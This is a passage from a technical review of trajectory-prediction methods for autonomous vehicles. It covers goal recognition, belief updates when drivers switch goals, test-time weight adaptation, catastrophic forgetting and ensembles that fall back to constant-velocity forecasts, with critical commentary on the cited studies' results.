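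Albrecht and colleagues tested IGP2 only in simulation, where its main benefit was shorter driving times. In one scenario, the self-driving car had to enter a road at a junction. With IGP2, it completed the drive in 7.2 seconds on average, compared with 12.9 seconds for a cautious version that always waited for priority traffic to clear. The test suited IGP2 because the simulated drivers chose from the same library of manoeuvres that IGP2 used to interpret their behaviour.

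In a further test, the researchers had a vehicle slow down as if to leave a roundabout or let the self-driving car in, then suddenly accelerate straight ahead. A version of IGP2 that planned only for the most probable goal and path had collisions in 2 to 3 percent of runs, while the full version, which also considered less likely goals, had none. In normal runs of the same two scenarios, planning for one goal had saved only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. That saving doesn't justify the collisions, although Albrecht and colleagues don't give the number of runs, and a few percent may mean a handful of crashes. The driver's behaviour was unexpected, but IGP2 was probably already considering going straight on as a possible goal.

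### Goal recognition on recorded traffic

*GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021) tested IGP2's goal recognition on drone footage of real vehicles at three German junctions and a roundabout. Because IGP2's planner is limited to a fixed set of manoeuvres, it sometimes found no plan that led to the goal the driver went on to reach, and IGP2 gives such goals a probability of zero. This happened in about 1 percent of samples at the roundabout and at one junction, 7 percent at the second junction and 10 percent at the third. The zero prior in the worked example is therefore a practical problem, and it can arise even when the designers haven't ruled out a goal on purpose.

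GRIT, the researchers' own method, replaces the planner with small decision trees trained on recorded drives. Each tree starts with a likelihood of 0.5 and multiplies it by a weight after each check on the vehicle. For the goal of going straight on at a T-junction, for example, being in the correct lane multiplies the likelihood by 1.97 and pointing slightly left multiplies it by 0.30, which leaves about 0.3. The priors come from how often drivers in the training data chose each goal. GRIT repeats the calculation from the vehicle's latest state instead of carrying its last answer forward. This prevents old evidence from distorting the result, but it also means that evidence can't accumulate over several seconds.

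GRIT was more accurate than IGP2 overall. A recurrent neural network that read the whole track was the most accurate, though GRIT came close to it at two of the four locations. GRIT's advantage is that engineers can prove properties of its decision trees. Brewitt and colleagues used a logic solver to check whether certain properties held for every possible input.

At the T-junction, vehicles from the west can use a left-turn lane or a straight-on lane. The solver proved that GRIT always ranks "turn left" first for a vehicle in the left-turn lane, whatever its speed or angle. Brewitt and colleagues call this a reasonable expectation, and for most drivers it is, but it also guarantees that GRIT will rank the wrong goal first for any driver who goes straight on from that lane, for as long as the driver stays in it. The solver found no such guarantee for the straight-on lane. If a car there were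 stationary, far from the junction and pointing slightly left, GRIT would give it a 0.80 probability of turning left.

The accuracy results leave out drivers whose goals were not listed. Brewitt and colleagues marked the goals by hand, allowed only those a vehicle could reach under the traffic rules, and discarded every vehicle that reached none of them. They don't report how many vehicles they discarded.

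GRIT also needs separate trees for each junction. *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) presents its successor, OGRIT, which uses one tree for each type of goal, such as leaving a roundabout, and finds the goals by searching the lane map, so it can be tested in a new place. After training on seven roundabouts from one dataset, OGRIT was tested at a roundabout from another, where it gave the true goal a clearly higher probability than IGP2 did. The recurrent network again did better, especially in the last 40 percent of each drive.

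For this test, the researchers reduced OGRIT to a single feature, the angle between the vehicle's heading and the goal, because it generalised well. They dropped the other features, including the lane feature. This fits the idea that a driver's own movement is a more reliable guide in a new place than the road markings. The support is weak because the new place was another roundabout, and the comparison would be too favourable if the researchers chose the feature after seeing results from that roundabout.

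### Goals that nobody listed

Bayes' rule can assign a high probability to a listed goal even when the true goal is missing from the list. Suppose two listed goals have equal priors, and the observed movement has a likelihood of 0.001 under one and 0.0001 under the other. Neither goal explains the movement well, but after rescaling, the first has a probability of 91 percent. The OGRIT paper acknowledges that its list of goal types may be incomplete and suggests that a later version could declare the goal "unknown" when every likelihood is low.

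*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) tests a similar idea with people on foot. A robot estimates how well its list of goals explains a person's movements, and spreads out its forecast when the fit is poor. In one test, a woman walked to two listed goals and then back to her starting point, which wasn't listed. The robot finished several seconds sooner than versions with a fixed level of confidence and was about equally safe, keeping about the same distance from her.

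A predictor also needs time to detect that its model is missing a goal. Bajcsy and colleagues calculated the shortest time in which a robot could become 90 percent sure that a pedestrian in a simulated bookshop wasn't heading for the door, the only goal in its model. Starting from an even prior, the robot needed between 0.9 and 2.7 seconds, depending on where the pedestrian began. It took longest in cramped corners, where every free direction was compatible with walking to the door. These times don't carry over directly to cars, because the pedestrian walked at 0.6 metres per second and the robot observed her only about twice a second. But when traffic boxes a driver in, the driver's goal is ambiguous for the same reason.

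### When the driver changes their mind

So far the driver's goal has stayed the same. If it changes, all the evidence for the old goal counts against the new one. Suppose a driver means to turn right, and 20 observations in a row each favour that goal by two to one. If the odds started even, they are now about a million to one. If the driver then decides to go straight on, the software needs 20 equally strong observations of the new goal just to get back to even odds.

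The usual remedy is to allow for a change of goal before each observation. With two goals and a probability $s$ of switching, the belief first becomes

$$b_t^-(g) = (1-s)\,b_{t-1}(g) + s\,\big(1-b_{t-1}(g)\big),$$

and Bayes' rule then applies as before. This puts a floor under every goal's probability, so no amount of old evidence can bury it. Applied to the same driver, it gives:

| Chance of a switch at each observation | Belief in "right" after 20 observations | Observations until "straight on" passes one half | Distance at 40 mph |
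|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9999% | 21 | 38 m |
| 0.01 | 99% | 6 | 11 m |
| 0.1 | 90% | 2 | 4 m |

This speed also makes the belief more sensitive to misleading observations. With $s = 0.1$, a driver who swings out around a pothole for two tenths of a second can produce two misleading observations, and the software will conclude that the driver no longer plans to turn right. With $s = 0.01$ it takes six such observations in a row, and with no switching it takes 21. A false alarm may lead to unnecessary braking, which risks rear-end collisions like those with Cruise and Zoox cars. At ten observations a second, setting $s = 0.1$ also means assuming that drivers change their minds about once a second, which is far too often for ordinary traffic.

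*Agents and Devices* (2018) uses a switching probability that shrinks over time, to $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. If the goal never changes, the log-probability that this model gives to the observed movements is at most $\log(t+1)$ lower than under a model with a fixed goal. After 99 observations, the movements are at most 100 times less probable under the switching model, which is a small loss per step. But the bound applies to overall fit, and a model can fit well on average and still raise a false alarm at a bad moment. *Target Prediction Under Deceptive Switching Strategies via Outlier-Robust Filtering* (2025) instead draws on quickest change detection, a branch of statistics that seeks to minimize the delay in detecting a change at a given rate of false alarms. Its model has only two targets, with known priors.

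### Changing goals and unknown habits

The fullest test of goal switching comes from Yin, Lu and Mou (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*. Their method revises its belief about the goal and, at the same time, about how strictly the target follows the shortest path. The probability of a step from $x$ to $x'$ by a target with goal $g$ is

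$$p(x' \mid x, g) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(-\alpha\,[\,d(x,x') + d(x',g) - d(x,g)\,]\big),$$

where $d$ is the shortest distance around any obstacles. The bracket is the detour, the extra distance that the step adds to the journey. A detour of half a unit multiplies the probability by 0.61 if $\alpha = 1$ and by 0.02 if $\alpha = 8$. The same sidestep is therefore weak evidence against a goal if the target tends to wander, and strong evidence if it usually takes the shortest path. Software with the wrong $\alpha$ will change its mind too slowly or too readily.

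Yin and colleagues compared four versions in 500 simulated runs on a grid with obstacles and 45 possible goals. Each target switched abruptly to a random new goal after 30 to 100 steps, and its $\alpha$ changed as well. The last column is the share of forecasts in which the target turned up in the most probable area:

| What the method revises | Average probability of the true goal | Correct position forecasts |
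|---|---|---|
| Belief about one fixed goal | 0.17 | 33% |
| The same, plus $\alpha$ | 0.16 | 34% |
| Belief about a goal that may change | 0.31 | 55% |
| The same, plus $\alpha$ | 0.34 | 61% |

Almost all of the improvement came from letting the goal change. Estimating $\alpha$ helped a little when the method allowed goal switches, and hardly at all when it didn't. The correct goal received an average probability of 0.34, far above the 0.02 expected from guessing among 45 goals, but most of the probability was still on wrong goals.

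The comparison favors the winning versions, because a method that assumes a single goal is bound to do badly when the goal keeps changing. A method that gradually forgets old evidence would be a stronger baseline. Yin and colleagues mention this option and object that someone has to tune the speed of forgetting, but they don't test it. Their own method also needs someone to choose a switching probability. They report no false-alarm rate, so the results show the benefit of switching but not how often the method detects a change of goal that didn't happen. The "unknown goals" of the title are unknown only in the sense that the software isn't told which of the 45 goals on a list is right, and every new destination came from that list.

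Yin and colleagues also tested the method on recordings of pedestrians, where its average error was 0.34 to 0.46 metres, depending on the place. SingularTrajectory, a neural network, had an error of 0.13 to 0.35 metres when only the best of its 20 forecasts counted, but 0.89 to 1.47 metres when the errors of all 20 were averaged. Yin and colleagues argue that the average matters more, since a robot can't know in advance which forecast is best. That is a fair criticism of best-of-K measures, but their own score appears to come from the mean of many sampled paths, which tends to be closer to the truth than a typical single sample, so the two averages aren't quite comparable. The recordings also don't mark when a pedestrian changed destination, so this test can't confirm the result on switching.

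In eight further runs, a drone or a four-legged robot moved around an area of 4.8 by 3.6 metres while a person changed its goal. The method kept up, taking about 2 milliseconds per step on a desktop computer. None of the tests involved cars, lanes or traffic rules, and the method as tested would miss some of the best evidence on a road because it tracks position but not speed, and updates its belief only when the target moves to a new grid cell. It would learn nothing from a car stopping at a junction, which IGP2 treats as a strong clue, and it would not detect that a vehicle in a turn lane was going much too fast to turn. Yin and colleagues note that a different cost could replace distance in the formula, and a version for traffic would need one that includes speed.

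*Online Intention Prediction via Control-Informed Learning* (2026) estimates the goal as a quantity, like a position on a map, instead of choosing it from a list. It keeps updating the estimate to fit the latest movements, so no goal starts with a probability of zero. In a test with a drone that had to avoid a no-fly zone, the early estimate had the general direction right but the goal wrong. It moved to the correct region only when the drone began its second turn. A driver about to turn left from a straight-on lane would be similarly hard to predict until the car slows or drifts.

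## Updating a predictor's weights during the drive

Once a driver is out of sight, an estimate of that driver's goal is no longer useful, and the predictor will be just as wrong about the next driver who does the same thing. Test-time training, a form of test-time adaptation, is meant to use errors on one driver to improve predictions for later ones. It updates the predictor's weights while the car drives, using the car's own record of where each road user went as labels.

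### The update loop and its delay

For a forecast that covers $\tau$ seconds, the loop runs as follows:

1. At time $t$, the predictor forecasts each road user's path, and the car stores the tracks and map it used.
2. The tracker follows the road users for $\tau$ seconds.
3. At time $t+\tau$, the car pairs the stored input with the recorded paths and computes the error.
4. The training software adjusts the weights to reduce that error.
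5. The predictor uses the new weights for its next forecast.

The car repeats this at every time step, so after the first $\tau$ seconds it gets a new label at each step, but that label is for a forecast made $\tau$ seconds earlier.

Suppose an oncoming car begins an illegal left turn at time zero and crosses the ego vehicle's lane two seconds later. The most useful training example would pair the car's motion just before the turn with its motion over the next six seconds. That example is complete only at six seconds, four seconds after the crossing. Labels for earlier forecasts are complete sooner, but they contain less of the turn, and none can include the crossing until it has happened.

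Training on part of a label shortens the wait before an update, but it may not improve the end of the forecast. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2024) inadvertently showed this in *T4P* when they tested an older method that updates only a predictor's last layer, using either full labels or labels covering the first half of the forecast period. With half labels, the final error was the same as without updates in all six tests. The last layer probably has separate weights for each future position, so a label that stops halfway never corrects the weights that produce the goal.

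### T4P: training on hidden pieces of the scene

Park and colleagues' predictor, T4P, updates the whole network. Earlier methods mostly did not update the deeper layers, because a few new examples can spoil what those layers learned from a large dataset. Each example also shows only one future, and ordinary training corrects only the predicted path closest to it.

T4P therefore adds a second task, masked reconstruction. The software hides parts of a scene that is already over, such as some lane centrelines and either the past or the future of a road user's track, and the network has to fill them in from what remains. To do this well, it has to learn how traffic and lanes fit together in the new place. The total loss is

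$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is the error of the closest predicted path and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}$ is the mean squared error of the reconstructed tracks and lanes. Reconstruction doesn't remove the delay, because it also uses the completed future track.

T4P also keeps a vector for each road user, called an actor-specific token, and adds it to the network's encoding of that road user's track. It gives each newly seen cyclist a copy of the general cyclist token and trains that copy while the cyclist is in view. When the scene ends, T4P averages all the cyclists' tokens to get the general cyclist token for the next scene.

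Park and colleagues trained the predictor on one dataset and ran it on another. The table gives the final error of the best of six paths. "Last layer" is the older method with full labels, which updates using a Kalman filter.

| Training data → new data | Forecast | No updates | Last layer | T4P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION → nuScenes | 3 s | 2.25 m | 1.95 m | 1.14 m |
| INTERACTION → Lyft | 3 s | 2.95 m | 1.65 m | 0.82 m |
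| nuScenes → Waymo | 3 s | 1.03 m | 1.06 m | 0.81 m |
| nuScenes → Lyft | 6 s | 2.58 m | 2.37 m | 1.82 m |
| Waymo → Lyft | 6 s | 1.35 m | 1.35 m | 1.17 m |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 6 s | 2.22 m | 2.14 m | 1.78 m |

T4P reduced the error in every transfer, by 13 to 72 percent. An even simpler update, which changed only the network's normalisation layers, had almost no effect. T4P's results are much stronger evidence of a benefit on unfamiliar data than DESTINE's, because T4P's test data came from a different source than its training data.

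The two largest gains came from predictors trained on INTERACTION, which was recorded mostly from drones and fixed cameras rather than from a moving car. In those cases, T4P was probably learning, in part, how the new dataset records traffic. Between datasets recorded from cars, the reduction was 13 to 29 percent. The comparison also lacks a predictor trained on the new dataset from the start, so it doesn't show how much of the avoidable error remained.

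Reconstruction helped most when T4P updated the deeper layers. In the transfer from nuScenes to Lyft, updating only the decoder gave a final error of about 2.07 metres with or without reconstruction. Updating every layer raised the error to 2.26 metres when the network trained on forecast errors alone, and lowered it to 1.82 metres when it also trained on reconstruction.

### T4P's successors

*MetaDAT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the network, reconstruction task and tokens of T4P, now an older baseline, but changes how the predictor prepares for updates and how it makes them.

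MetaDAT adds a training stage, called meta-learning, to find weights that forecast well after a few updates, whereas ordinary training optimizes the weights to forecast well as they are. This stage takes a scene from the original dataset, makes four updates as if the car were driving through it, and measures the remaining error. It then changes the starting weights to reduce that error.

MetaDAT also adjusts the size of its updates. If $g_p$ is the gradient at update $p$, the direction in which the error rises fastest, then the step size $\alpha$ changes by

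$$\alpha_p = \alpha_{p-1} + \gamma\; g_{p-1}\cdot g_{p-2},$$

where $\gamma$ is a small constant. Two successive gradients that point the same way suggest that the steps are too short, so $\alpha$ grows. If they point in opposite directions, the last step probably overshot, and $\alpha$ shrinks. In practice, MetaDAT averages over several updates and keeps a separate step size for each layer.

Finally, MetaDAT trains again on any example whose error is more than three standard deviations above the recent average.

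Across three short-term transfers, MetaDAT's mean final error was 0.65 metres, compared with 0.74 for a rerun of T4P and 0.98 without updates. Across two six-second transfers, the errors were 2.01, 2.16 and 2.85 metres respectively. MetaDAT also improved the top path, which matters because T4P's headline results are based only on the best of six predicted paths. In the short-term transfer from Lyft to nuScenes, the top path's average error was 1.05 metres with T4P and 0.86 with MetaDAT.

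Most of this improvement came from the meta-learning stage. The extra training on hard examples helped slightly with short forecasts but did not reduce the final error of long ones. MetaDAT still waits until the whole forecast period has passed before it uses a label, so a six-second forecast means a six-second delay.

In *Real-time Online Learning Trajectory Prediction via Efficient Latent Predictor*, Peng, Chaudhary and Yin (2026) argue that existing methods take too long to train for real-time use. Their predictor updates only a small module. They report about 9.9 percent better accuracy than earlier online methods and up to 54 percent less update time.

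### Updating one layer or adding a few weights

*Expanding the Deployment Envelope of Behavior Prediction via Adaptive Meta-Learning* (Ivanovic, Harrison and Pavone, 2022) describes a predictor that avoids most of the delay by learning from the next position alone. It keeps its deeper layers fixed and treats the last layer's weights as uncertain quantities, which a Kalman filter revises separately for each road user. On data with ten positions per second, the first label is ready after a tenth of a second.

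A toy version with one weight shows how the filter works. Let the predicted movement per step be $w\Phi$, where $\Phi$ is the car's speed. In training data with two positions per second, a car covers half a second's travel per step, so the predictor learns $w = 0.5$. In new data with ten positions per second, the right value is 0.1. After each step, the filter computes

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + K e, \qquad K = \frac{S\,\Phi}{S\,\Phi^2 + \sigma^2},$$

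where $e$ is the observed movement minus the predicted one, $S$ is the filter's uncertainty about $w$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of movement that nobody could predict. For a car at 10 m/s, the predictor expects 5 metres and the tracker measures 1, so $e = -4$. With $S = 0.04$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, $K$ is 0.08, and one observation lowers $w$ to 0.18. A second lowers it to 0.14. If the movement were much less predictable, with $\sigma^2 = 100$, the first observation would lower $w$ only to 0.48.

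This mismatch occurred when the researchers moved a predictor from nuScenes to Lyft's data. The forecasts overshot at first because Lyft records positions five times as often, but half a second of observation largely corrected them. The predictor adapted quickly, but to a recording format rather than to Palo Alto's streets or drivers.

Ivanovic and colleagues updated the last layer before the drive with collected Lyft data, and needed only about 200 samples to beat fine-tuning (continuing ordinary training on the new data). During simulated driving, fine-tuning the whole network was slightly more accurate than updating the last layer, but too slow for real time.

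Park and colleagues later tested this method against T4P, with less favourable results. In their short-term transfers, its updates reduced the mean final error from 4.50 metres to 2.32, but an ordinary predictor without updates had an error of 2.07. They attribute this to how the modified network samples its forecasts. Methods often perform below their best when competitors rerun them, but this case is still a warning that a large improvement can start from a poor predictor.

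Kothari, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Motion Style Transfer*, keep all the original weights and add a few new ones. If a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$, their method, MoSA, changes the output to

$$W h + B A h.$$

$A$ reduces the input to a few numbers and $B$ expands them again. For a layer with 512 inputs and outputs, $W$ has 262,144 weights, while $A$ and $B$ together have 3,072 if $A$ reduces the input to three numbers. $B$ starts at zero, so the predictor initially behaves as before. Kothari and colleagues assume that people everywhere head for goals and avoid collisions, and that only a few aspects of their "motion style", such as preferred speed, differ between places or types of road user.

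Small matrices were added to a pedestrian predictor and trained on 30 recorded trajectories to adapt it to cyclists. This reduced the final error of the best of 20 predicted paths from 58 pixels to 42, compared with 46 for fine-tuning the whole network. When a pedestrian predictor was moved to a new junction, training the added matrices on 30 trajectories reduced the error from 33 pixels to 20. Retraining only the existing encoder reduced it to 21, so the added matrices had little advantage there.

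MoSA used more data than the figure of 30 suggests, because the researchers chose the best version of each model using separate validation trajectories, 80 for the cyclists and 40 for the junction. A company entering a new city could collect that many trajectories in a day, but a car could not collect them from one driver at a junction.

| Method | What it updates | New data | When it can start |
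|---|---|---|---|
| T4P (Park and colleagues) | All weights, plus a token for each road user | A continuous stream | After a full forecast period |
| Last layer (Ivanovic and colleagues) | One layer, separately for each road user | About half a second to correct the recording rate; 200 samples to beat fine-tuning | After one time step |
| MoSA (Kothari and colleagues) | Small added matrices | 10 to 30 trajectories, plus those for validation | After engineers collect data and train offline |

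MoSA's results also show that the right weights to update depend on what has changed. When the researchers moved a predictor from cars to trucks at the same junction, adapting only the part that encodes motion worked best, and adapting the part that encodes the scene made forecasts worse. For pedestrians at a new junction, the reverse was true. A person chose which part to adapt in each case. That choice would be difficult on the road, where there is no way to know in advance whether the place or the traffic is unusual.

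### Adapting the car's own plan

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies test-time adaptation to networks that turn sensor data into a driving plan. The method, P²-TTA, adapts perception and the ego vehicle's planning. It doesn't train on where other road users went, so its results are only indirect evidence about trajectory predictors.

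P²-TTA combines two signals. One is the entropy of the network's perception outputs, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the network gives an object a probability of one half. Reducing entropy makes the outputs more confident, whether or not they are correct. The other signal is the difference between the ego vehicle's planned position and the position it reached. The position reached serves as the label and is available by the next frame.

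The method changes only about 30,000 of the 132 million weights in a network called UniAD. To guard against harmful updates, it keeps the new weights close to a running average of recent ones, and it restores the old weights if the new ones would not have produced a better plan for the last step.

Fang and colleagues measured how much the method reduced the errors caused by bad sensor data. Severe image noise raised UniAD's average planning error from 0.94 metres to 1.38, and adaptation lowered it to 1.25, removing 30 percent of the increase. The noise also raised the collision rate from 0.29 to 0.95 percent, and adaptation lowered it to 0.72 percent, still more than twice the rate with clean images. Across six networks, adaptation removed an average of 36 percent of the increase in planning error. However, that average includes one network whose error rose by only 2 centimetres, nearly all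 of which adaptation removed. Without that network, the average is about 25 percent.

These tests altered the car's sensor data with noise, fog, snow, brightness changes or position errors. The traffic stayed the same, so the tests don't show that the method helps with unfamiliar behaviour.

Most of the tests also replayed recorded drives, so the ego vehicle's true position came from the original driver rather than from the car's own plan. If a self-driving car planned a bad path and followed it accurately, its position would match the plan and P²-TTA would have little error to correct. Fang and colleagues show a simulated drive in which the unadapted car hit a vehicle that cut in and the adapted car didn't, but one case isn't enough to establish that the method works when the car follows its own plans.

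### Wrong labels and lost skills

A predictor that updates during the drive also learns from the tracker's mistakes. If the tracker swaps the identities of two cars in neighbouring lanes, the record shows two sudden lane changes that never happened. MetaDAT trains again on the largest errors, so it would give such a mistake extra weight, because tracking faults and real but surprising manoeuvres both produce unusually large errors. The published transfer tests took their labels from the datasets' tracks, but a car updating itself in traffic would have only its onboard tracks, which are usually less accurate.

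Some designs limit the harm. T4P caps the size of each gradient, which limits how far one bad example can move the weights. Ivanovic and colleagues' filter learns less from movement it rates as unpredictable, as in the toy calculation, but each car's movement can look smooth right up to an identity swap. P²-TTA's rollback reverses updates that would have worsened the last plan. In the UniAD test, removing the rollback raised the collision rate slightly above the unadapted network's.

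Even when the labels are correct, training on new scenes can make a predictor lose older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *H2C* (2025) warns that most neural trajectory predictors suffer from it when they learn a series of new scenarios, and that poor forecasts in the forgotten ones may make driving less safe. T4P's main comparison measures errors only on the new dataset, so it can't show whether the predictor got worse on the old one.

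*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss in planners rather than predictors. The researchers updated two trained planners offline on seven groups of scenarios in turn. One, Diffusion Planner, passed 48 of 56 simulated scenarios before the updates. After training through small added modules, with the original weights frozen, it failed 28 of those 48 and passed only two that it had failed before. Training only a few weights therefore doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. When the researchers mixed in up to 512 stored examples from each earlier group, the planner failed one scenario it had originally passed and passed two it had originally failed.

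These updates ran for tens of thousands of steps, far longer than an adaptation during one drive would. But the engineers had advantages that a car lacks, including correct labels and time to test the result. Even so, none of the 24 main runs measurably improved on the original planner in simulated driving.

Designers can limit forgetting by discarding the network's weight updates. In its nuScenes tests, P²-TTA returns to the original weights at each new scene, and an engineer can remove MoSA's added matrices to restore the old predictor. But a reset also erases anything useful the network learned, so the predictor will be no better at anticipating the next driver who makes the same illegal turn.

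### Running time and approval

Updating the weights takes more computing than forecasting alone. On a workstation graphics processor, T4P updated at every step and kept up with data arriving ten times a second. When Park and colleagues updated only once every 20 steps, the speed rose to 24 frames a second, but the average error increased from 0.39 to 0.81 metres. On data-centre hardware, P²-TTA's updates took an average of 20 milliseconds across six networks and 47 milliseconds for UniAD. Real-time updating therefore looks feasible, though a car's computer also has to run the rest of the driving software.

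Validation is a harder problem. Companies test a software release before they install it, and the Cruise and Waymo recalls identified the affected vehicles by release. If each car changes its own weights, two cars with the same release may forecast the same scene differently, and a crash investigator would need the exact weights at the time of the crash. Logging every update would help investigators reconstruct a crash, but it wouldn't show that the next update is safe before the car uses it.

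P²-TTA limits how far each update can move the weights from a running average, but the average moves too, so many small updates can still take the weights far from the version the engineers tested. Its rollback checks only the last planned position, which is a weak indicator of collisions. In one UniAD test with the safeguards on, training on the planning signal alone reduced the path error by 9 centimetres, while the collision rate rose from 0.95 to 0.99 percent.

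A company can avoid most of these problems by collecting data during drives and updating the predictor offline. Li and colleagues propose comparing each update with the version in service and counting the scenarios that the old version passed and the new one fails. This count is much more informative than an average error. In their tests, updated versions of a planner called PlanTF matched recorded driving more closely than the original in six of 12 runs, but drove worse in simulation in all 12. Checking updates this way delays them by days or weeks, instead of seconds.

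### A place, a habit or a sudden act

The transfer tests show that updates help a predictor adjust to a new dataset, where the streets, drivers and recording format all change. MoSA gives the clearest evidence about adapting to a new place, because its junctions all came from one drone dataset. After training on 30 trajectories from a new junction, the predictor gave more weight to goals across a stretch of road where pedestrians tended to cross, a pattern absent from its original training data. A similar update might have helped in Tempe if Uber's software had classed the people crossing there as pedestrians.

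There is some evidence that T4P's tokens adapt to individuals. In the transfer from nuScenes to Lyft, adding them reduced the final error from 2.22 metres to 1.82, and the benefit shrank when the researchers shortened the scenes. A driver who brakes late at one junction may well do so at the next, and a token can store that. But the tokens also learn 50 times faster than the other weights, and their average carries over to the next scene, so part of the gain may come from learning about the new dataset in general.

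The token also can't store a habit until it has been observed. The long-term scenes averaged about 33 time steps, and the first label from a scene was complete only after 12 of them. Wang and colleagues describe a method that stores past forecasts with their outcomes instead of changing weights, but it also has to wait for the outcomes.

None of these studies reports separate results for road users who suddenly did something unexpected. Updating after a single time step is fast enough in principle, but one step of an illegal left turn shows only that the car has slowed or drifted a little. A predictor with frozen weights already receives that movement as input. The update would have to teach the predictor that the drift means a left turn, but a tenth of a second of motion doesn't include an example of drift leading to a turn.

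Updates are better suited to sudden behavior that becomes common. When roadworks close a turn lane, the paths of the first few drivers who turn left from the straight-on lane can serve as training labels, which could improve forecasts for later drivers. If MoSA's results carry over to cars, a few dozen such turns might be enough. One robotaxi passing the junction twice a day would take weeks to record that many, so the company would have to pool recordings from its whole fleet.

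## Detecting an unfamiliar scene and switching predictors

Properly checked weight updates take days or weeks to reach a company's cars. In the meantime, a car can try to recognise when its learned forecast is unreliable, then switch to a simpler predictor or drive more cautiously. This could be easier than predicting an unusual manoeuvre, because the car only has to detect that something is wrong. But it has to detect this in time, and the fallback has to work better than relying on the original forecast.

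### A router that picks the better forecast

*Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) pairs MTR with a constant-velocity model, which assumes that every road user keeps its current speed and direction. The constant-velocity model can't overfit a dataset because it isn't trained on data, but it never predicts a turn or a stop.

A third component, the router, reads the scene, scores both forecasts and outputs the one with the higher score. For each training scene, the software checked which forecast had been closer to the recorded path. The router learned to give that one the higher score by minimising

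$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R(s, \hat{x}_{\text{better}}) - R(s, \hat{x}_{\text{worse}})\big),$$

where $s$ is the scene, $\hat{x}$ a forecast and $R$ its score. Suppose the router gives MTR's forecast a score of 3 and the constant-velocity forecast a score of 1. If $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as is usual for this loss, the loss is 0.13 if MTR's forecast was better and 2.13 if it was worse. (The paper calls $\sigma$ a ReLU, but then the loss would be infinite whenever the router ranked a pair wrongly, so this is probably a slip.)

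Li and colleagues trained the router alongside MTR. A fully trained MTR usually beats constant velocity on familiar scenes, so a router trained only on its forecasts would have few examples of MTR doing worse. Early in training, MTR often does worse, which gives the router examples of both outcomes without any data from unfamiliar scenes. But a half-trained MTR's mistakes may differ from those a fully trained one makes in a new city, and the researchers didn't test how similar they are.

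They trained the ensemble on vehicles from Waymo's data and tested it on the first Argoverse dataset, then did the reverse. The table gives the final error in metres. For MTR, this is the error of the best of six predicted paths, while the constant-velocity predictor produces only one.

| Predictor | Tested on Argoverse | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| MTR, trained on the other dataset | 12.88 | 9.79 |
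| Constant velocity | 8.04 | 16.64 |
| Ensemble with the learned router | 7.14 | 8.38 |
| MTR, trained on the same dataset | 0.84 | 1.53 |

The ensemble outperformed both of its predictors in both transfer directions. Its final error was 11 percent lower than the better predictor's on Argoverse and 14 percent lower on Waymo. On Argoverse, the better predictor was constant velocity, whose single path was much closer to the actual path than the best of MTR's six. The paper's discussion places this result in the opposite transfer, which contradicts its own results. Replacing MTR with Wayformer gave nearly the same results.

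The ensemble missed in 54 percent of the Argoverse cases and was still far less accurate than an MTR trained on local data. A router can only choose from the forecasts it receives, so it cannot choose a correct one before an illegal left turn unless MTR has predicted the turn.

MTR's errors in this test are suspiciously large. Its final error on Argoverse was 15 times higher after training on Waymo's data than after training on Argoverse. In Yao's transfers between Waymo and Argoverse 2, no predictor's best-of-six error doubled. Li and colleagues write that the input format was the same for both datasets, but errors this large seem more likely to come from a mismatch in the data than from unfamiliar driving. If so, a router would help much less with a predictor properly adapted to the new data.

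The ensemble's gain over MTR grew with forecast length, from 4.1 percent after one time step to 57.3 percent after 80 steps, or eight seconds. Over a tenth of a second, almost any forecast resembles constant velocity, so the choice of predictor hardly matters. The size of the eight-second gain is consistent with the transfer to Argoverse, but the gain is hard to interpret because scenes in the first Argoverse dataset contain only three seconds of future motion. On entirely familiar data, the ensemble did slightly worse than MTR alone because the router sometimes picked the wrong forecast.

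Li and colleagues also tried a router that switched to constant velocity whenever the predictions of three separately trained copies of MTR differed too much. Its final error was 9.98 metres on Argoverse and 14.97 on Waymo. On each dataset, using only whichever predictor was better on that dataset would have been more accurate. Differences between the copies' predictions were evidently a poor indicator of MTR's errors, perhaps because networks with the same design and training data tend to make the same mistakes.

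### Mixing forecasts instead of switching

A hard switch discards one forecast. RuleFuser, which Wang and colleagues describe alongside the ensemble, instead adds up the evidence for each candidate path from a rule-based planner and a learned model. The learned model dominates in familiar scenes, where it supplies strong evidence, but it should supply little in unfamiliar ones, so the rule-based planner determines the path. This works only if the network is less certain in unfamiliar scenes, and networks are often just as confident there.

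*Online Aggregation of Trajectory Predictors* (Tong, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) combines three networks, trained in Boston, Singapore and Las Vegas, with a rule-based predictor. Each predictor's weight rises when it gave a high probability to the position the road user reached next, so the method doesn't rely on a network's own certainty. Updating the weights resembles revising a belief about a driver's goal, except that the belief is about which predictor to trust. An optional discount makes old results count for less, so the weights can change again when the car moves from a suburb to a city centre.

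Tong and colleagues report that the mixture roughly matched or beat the best single predictor, both in Pittsburgh and on Lyft's data. They needed a faster update rule because the standard one took roughly 25 times as long to settle on good weights. The method weights predictors only by how well they predict the next position. Assuming constant velocity nearly always works well for that, so a predictor could get a high weight and still be useless for a six-second forecast.

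### When constant motion is a good fallback

Constant velocity did well on Argoverse partly because MTR did so badly. In *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026) compared constant velocity with a learned predictor that worked properly. Their small recurrent network received only the target's five-second track from Argoverse 2, without a map or other road users, and predicted a single path for the next six seconds. They reduced the observed positions from ten per second to one. The study varies how often the predictor observes a road user, not how the road user behaves, and its training and test scenes come from the same dataset.

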